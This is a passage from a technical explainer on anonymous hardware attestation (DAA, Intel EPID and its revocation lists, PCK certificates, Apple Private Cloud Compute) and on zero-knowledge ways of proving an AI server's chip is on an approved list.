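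Brickell, Camenisch and Chen solved this problem in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004) with a special kind of group signature. A group signature shows that some member of a group signed a message, without showing which member. In most such schemes a manager can identify the signer, but in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) nobody can. The Trusted Computing Group adopted DAA for version 1.2 of the TPM.

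A DAA signature also contains a pseudonym:

`N = ζ^f`

Here *f* is a secret number inside the TPM, and *N* is the pseudonym that the verifier sees. The base *ζ* (zeta) is a number that the TPM can derive from the verifier's name with a hash function. The calculation uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *N* to *f*. The TPM also proves that *N* contains the same *f* that the issuer certified, so it can't make up an arbitrary new pseudonym.

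As a toy example, suppose *f* is 7 and every result is the remainder after division by 23. A verifier whose name gives the base 2 always sees 13, the remainder of 2^7 (128). Another, whose name gives the base 3, always sees 2, the remainder of 3^7 (2,187). Each can recognise the TPM when it returns. To discover that 13 and 2 belong to the same TPM, they would have to find *f*, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible in the groups real systems use.

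A verifier can change its base from time to time so that old pseudonyms expire. It can also let the TPM choose a random base for every signature, so that even that verifier can't link two of them. Camenisch treats the choice as risk management, because a pseudonym that appears suspiciously often may indicate a copied key, and the verifier loses this warning if the bases are random.

In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used ProVerif to find a privacy flaw in the original scheme, and they published a fix. An attacker could exploit the flaw just by listening.

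The software around the chip can also reveal which chip it is. Camenisch notes that a corrupted host can break the anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. An AI server could do this unintentionally by using the same channel key for all its customers, who could then compare keys. To avoid this, it would need a new key for each customer.

### How a device joins an EPID group and signs

Intel developed DAA into Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), mainly to improve revocation. In a 2010 paper, Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, describe a compact version. The issuer, such as Intel, has a secret number γ for the group. It publishes a matching public key and some fixed group elements, including *g1*, *h1* and *h2*. A device joins as follows:

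1. The device chooses two random numbers, *f* and *y1*. It sends the issuer `C = h1^f · h2^y1` and proves that it knows both numbers. The random *y1* hides *f*.
2. The issuer chooses random numbers *x* and *y2*, and uses its secret to calculate `A = (g1 · C · h2^y2)^(1/(x + γ))`. It sends *A*, *x* and *y2* to the device.
3. The device adds *y1* and *y2* to get *y*, and checks the result against the issuer's public key. The numbers *A*, *x* and *y* are now its membership certificate for *f*.

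Only someone who knows γ can issue such a certificate, but the issuer never learns *f*. If the device showed its certificate when it signs, the issuer would recognise *A*, and verifiers could match it across signatures. The device therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid certificate without revealing it.

The simplest proof of this kind shows that someone knows the secret *f* behind a public value `K = B^f`:

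1. The prover chooses a random number *r* and sends `t = B^r`.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*.
3. The prover sends `s = r − c·f`.
4. The verifier checks that `t = B^s · K^c`.

The check succeeds because the terms with *f* cancel, leaving *B^r*. The random *r* hides *f* in the answer. A prover who doesn't know *f* might prepare for one challenge, but anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could calculate *f* from the answers. To turn the proof into a signature, the prover replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of the values and the message. For attestation, the message would be the contents of the quote.

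An EPID signature combines several such proofs. The device picks a new random *B* for each signature and calculates *K*. It hides its certificate by multiplying *A* by a random factor, then proves that the hidden certificate is valid and that *K* was calculated from the *f* in that certificate. It connects the two proofs by using the same random number and the same answer for *f* in both equations. Since *B* and the other random values change, two signatures from one device look unrelated, even to the issuer.

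Brickell and Li's signatures are 257 bytes long at the higher of their two security levels, compared with about 2,800 bytes for an earlier version of EPID. They leave out DAA's pseudonym for a named verifier but say it would be easy to restore. Intel promoted this option commercially. According to its *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, a service provider and a user could agree to let that provider, but no one else, link the device's transactions.

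The anonymity could fail in two ways. First, for keys that it puts into chips at the factory, Intel describes a different procedure, in which it generates each member's secret key itself and then destroys its copy. If Intel kept a copy, it could calculate *B^f* for any signature and recognise the device. Second, a large quantum computer could later calculate *f* from the *B* and *K* in a saved signature, and then find every other saved signature from the same device.

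### Revoking a chip that nobody can name

If an attacker publishes a device's key, *f*, revocation is fairly simple. The issuer adds *f* to a list, and the verifier calculates *B^f* for each listed value and rejects the signature if any result equals *K*. This requires no extra work from the device, but anyone can use the published *f* to recognise all the device's earlier signatures, including legitimate ones.

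An attacker who copies a key usually has no reason to publish it. Brickell and Li give the example of a pirate who uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a key for protected films, then hides the film key inside copying software. Investigators who find the software can trace the film key to the EPID signature used to get it. They then know the signature was fraudulent, but not which device's key made it.

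EPID handles this with a second list, which contains the *B* and *K* from each fraudulent signature. Before it accepts a device, the verifier sends the current list, and the device has to prove for every entry that its own secret did not produce it:

`K = B^f, and K_i ≠ B_i^f for every entry i on the list`

A device whose key made a listed signature can't complete the proof. Every honest device has to do the extra work too, because the verifier can't tell which device it is talking to and therefore can't look it up. The main cost of EPID is exponentiation, or raising numbers to large powers. A basic signature takes four exponentiations, and each list entry adds three, or two if the device combines the proofs:

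| Entries on the list | Exponentiations to sign | With combined proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 34 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 2,004 |

Brickell and Li accepted this drawback because they expected revocation to be rare. They assumed that each device would have to be attacked physically, which is less reassuring after the cheap attacks of 2025 and 2026. When a revocation list grows too long, Intel suggests moving the uncompromised devices into a new group and revoking the old one, but this takes a lot of work to exclude a few compromised chips.

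### Why Intel moved its servers to per-platform certificates

Early SGX machines used EPID, and Intel's own online service checked their quotes. Intel required a commercial licence for any production application that used the service. Large data centres wanted to run their own checks, so Intel introduced the current system of PCK certificates and open-source software, according to its certificate service page. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support only the new system.

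Intel discontinued the EPID service on 2 April 2025. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, many of the products that used it were past their servicing lifetimes, and newer products supported only PCK certificates.

Intel could have supported local checking without abandoning anonymity, because anyone with the group's public key and the revocation lists can verify an EPID signature. But ordinary certificates are simpler, since they work with standard software and let a client block one machine without making all the others do more work.

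The change from EPID reduced privacy for the machines. An older Intel page lists "increased privacy protections" among EPID's features. With EPID, a verifier learned that a quote came from a group that typically had millions of members. Now everyone who receives the certificate chain sees the PPID. But Intel needs to know less about who is checking quotes, because clients can use cached certificates instead of sending each quote to Intel.

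This seems a reasonable trade for a company's servers, but less so for somebody who runs an Intel server at home.

### Hiding the user instead of the chip

An AI service can also leave the chip's identifier visible and hide who is using the chip. Apple does this in Private Cloud Compute, and its published description of the system covers both the user's network address and the choice of server:

1. The user's device obtains single-use credentials through blind signatures. Apple signs each credential without seeing it, so it can later confirm that a request comes from a valid user but can't connect it to the device that received the credential.
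2. Apple's load balancer suggests a small set of servers. The device checks their measurements against the public log and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
3. The device sends the request through a relay that another company runs. The relay replaces the device's network address with its own.
4. The load balancer forwards the request to a server. It sees some information about the request, such as which model it needs, but nothing that identifies the user.

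No single party has all the information needed to connect a person with a prompt:

| Party | User's network address | Prompt | Server used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes | No | No |
| Load balancer | No | No | Yes |
| Server | No | Yes | Yes |

The relay and Apple could still match their records if they worked together, perhaps by comparing the times and sizes of messages. A relay also doesn't hide a user's name if she types it into the prompt.

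Limits on routing protect users from a targeted attack. Suppose an attacker has compromised one of 2,000 servers and wants to read the lawyer's prompts. If the load balancer could recognise her, it could send all of them to that server. If each prompt were instead encrypted to one randomly chosen server, she would have to send about 1,400 prompts before the attacker had an even chance of reading one. If her device encrypted each prompt to 20 random servers, any of which could decrypt it, the number would fall to about 70. Encrypting to more servers makes it easier to find a free one but increases the risk that one of them is compromised.

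Apple says outsiders can test statistically whether the load balancer chooses servers fairly. This test requires telling the servers apart, so in this case an identifier that customers can see helps protect their privacy.

Apple's approach is harder to apply to business services. A firm normally sends an account key with each request so the provider can bill the firm, and the key identifies the firm even if the request goes through a relay. Blind credentials could solve this if the firm bought them in advance, but the provider would have more trouble tracing misuse.

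### Can an approved list work without visible identifiers?

Approved-chip lists, ownership endorsements and single-chip revocation all need an identifier. Intel's article on EPID presents the lack of one as an advantage, because a verifier that has checked a hundred signatures can't tell whether they came from a hundred devices or just one. This would help a dishonest AI provider with one copied key, because the customer would see no repeated identifier to make her suspicious.

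A zero-knowledge proof could show that a chip is on an approved list without showing which entry it is. The list's maintainer would hash the approved PPIDs in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value remained, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. To show that a PPID is on the list, a prover needs only the neighbouring hashes on the way to the root, which is 14 hashes for a list of 10,000 chips and 20 for a million. The prover would use them to prove this statement:

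`I have a valid quote with measurement M and report data D, and its PPID is in the tree with root R`

The customer would see *M*, *D* and *R*, but not the quote or the PPID. In their work on Data Center Execution Assurance, Rezabek and colleagues suggest this kind of proof for lists of approved cloud providers and say it would also suit lists of PPIDs. The same method could prove that the quote's PIID has an unexpired ownership endorsement from a trusted signer.

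Developers have built or designed several of the necessary parts for other purposes. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* describes software that checks an Intel quote outside a blockchain and submits only a proof of the result, because checking the quote on Ethereum is too expensive. A TikTok project aims to prove that an attestation service carried out its checks correctly, so that customers don't have to trust the service. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (2026) describes a design for digital identity wallets that includes a zero-knowledge prover for SGX quotes, but according to the paper, most users lack the resources to run the prover efficiently.

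The work closest to hiding a chip's identity concerns people's certificates. *zk-X509* (2026) shows how to prove that someone holds a valid certificate that its issuer has not revoked, while keeping the certificate secret. The holder also signs a fixed message for each application, and a hash of that signature becomes a pseudonym. An Intel server can't directly create a pseudonym this way, because the PCE uses the PCK only to certify other enclaves. None of these projects appears to prove that a chip is on an approved list while hiding which chip it is.

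Speed would be one difficulty, because each proof would have to cover at least four signatures, from the quote up to Intel's root certificate, as well as the patch data and revocation lists. A customer who sends her own nonce gets a new quote, which needs a new proof. The server could avoid this by making one proof when it starts, for a key it would use to sign every nonce. But all its customers would see the same key and could use it to recognise the VM. To get both speed and privacy, the server would have to prepare proofs for many single-use keys in advance.

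The customer would also have to know that everyone else was using the same list. A dishonest maintainer could give her a root for a list with only one chip on it, so the proof would identify that chip. Publishing each new root in a public log would expose this.

Removing a bad chip would be much easier than with EPID. The maintainer would publish a new root without that chip, and honest servers would do almost no extra work. But the maintainer has to know which chip to remove, and a customer who discovers that a session was fraudulent can't identify the chip from an anonymous proof.

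Giving each machine a different pseudonym for each customer would help with this. The maintainer could give each machine a secret random number and put a hash of the PPID and that number on the list. The machine would then create its pseudonym by hashing the secret number with the customer's name, and prove that it had used the right number. Hashing the PPID with the customer's name would not be safe, because anyone with a list of PPIDs could try each one until it matched. Fake servers sharing one copied key would all show the customer the same pseudonym, which she could block or report to the maintainer, who could work out which chip it belonged to.
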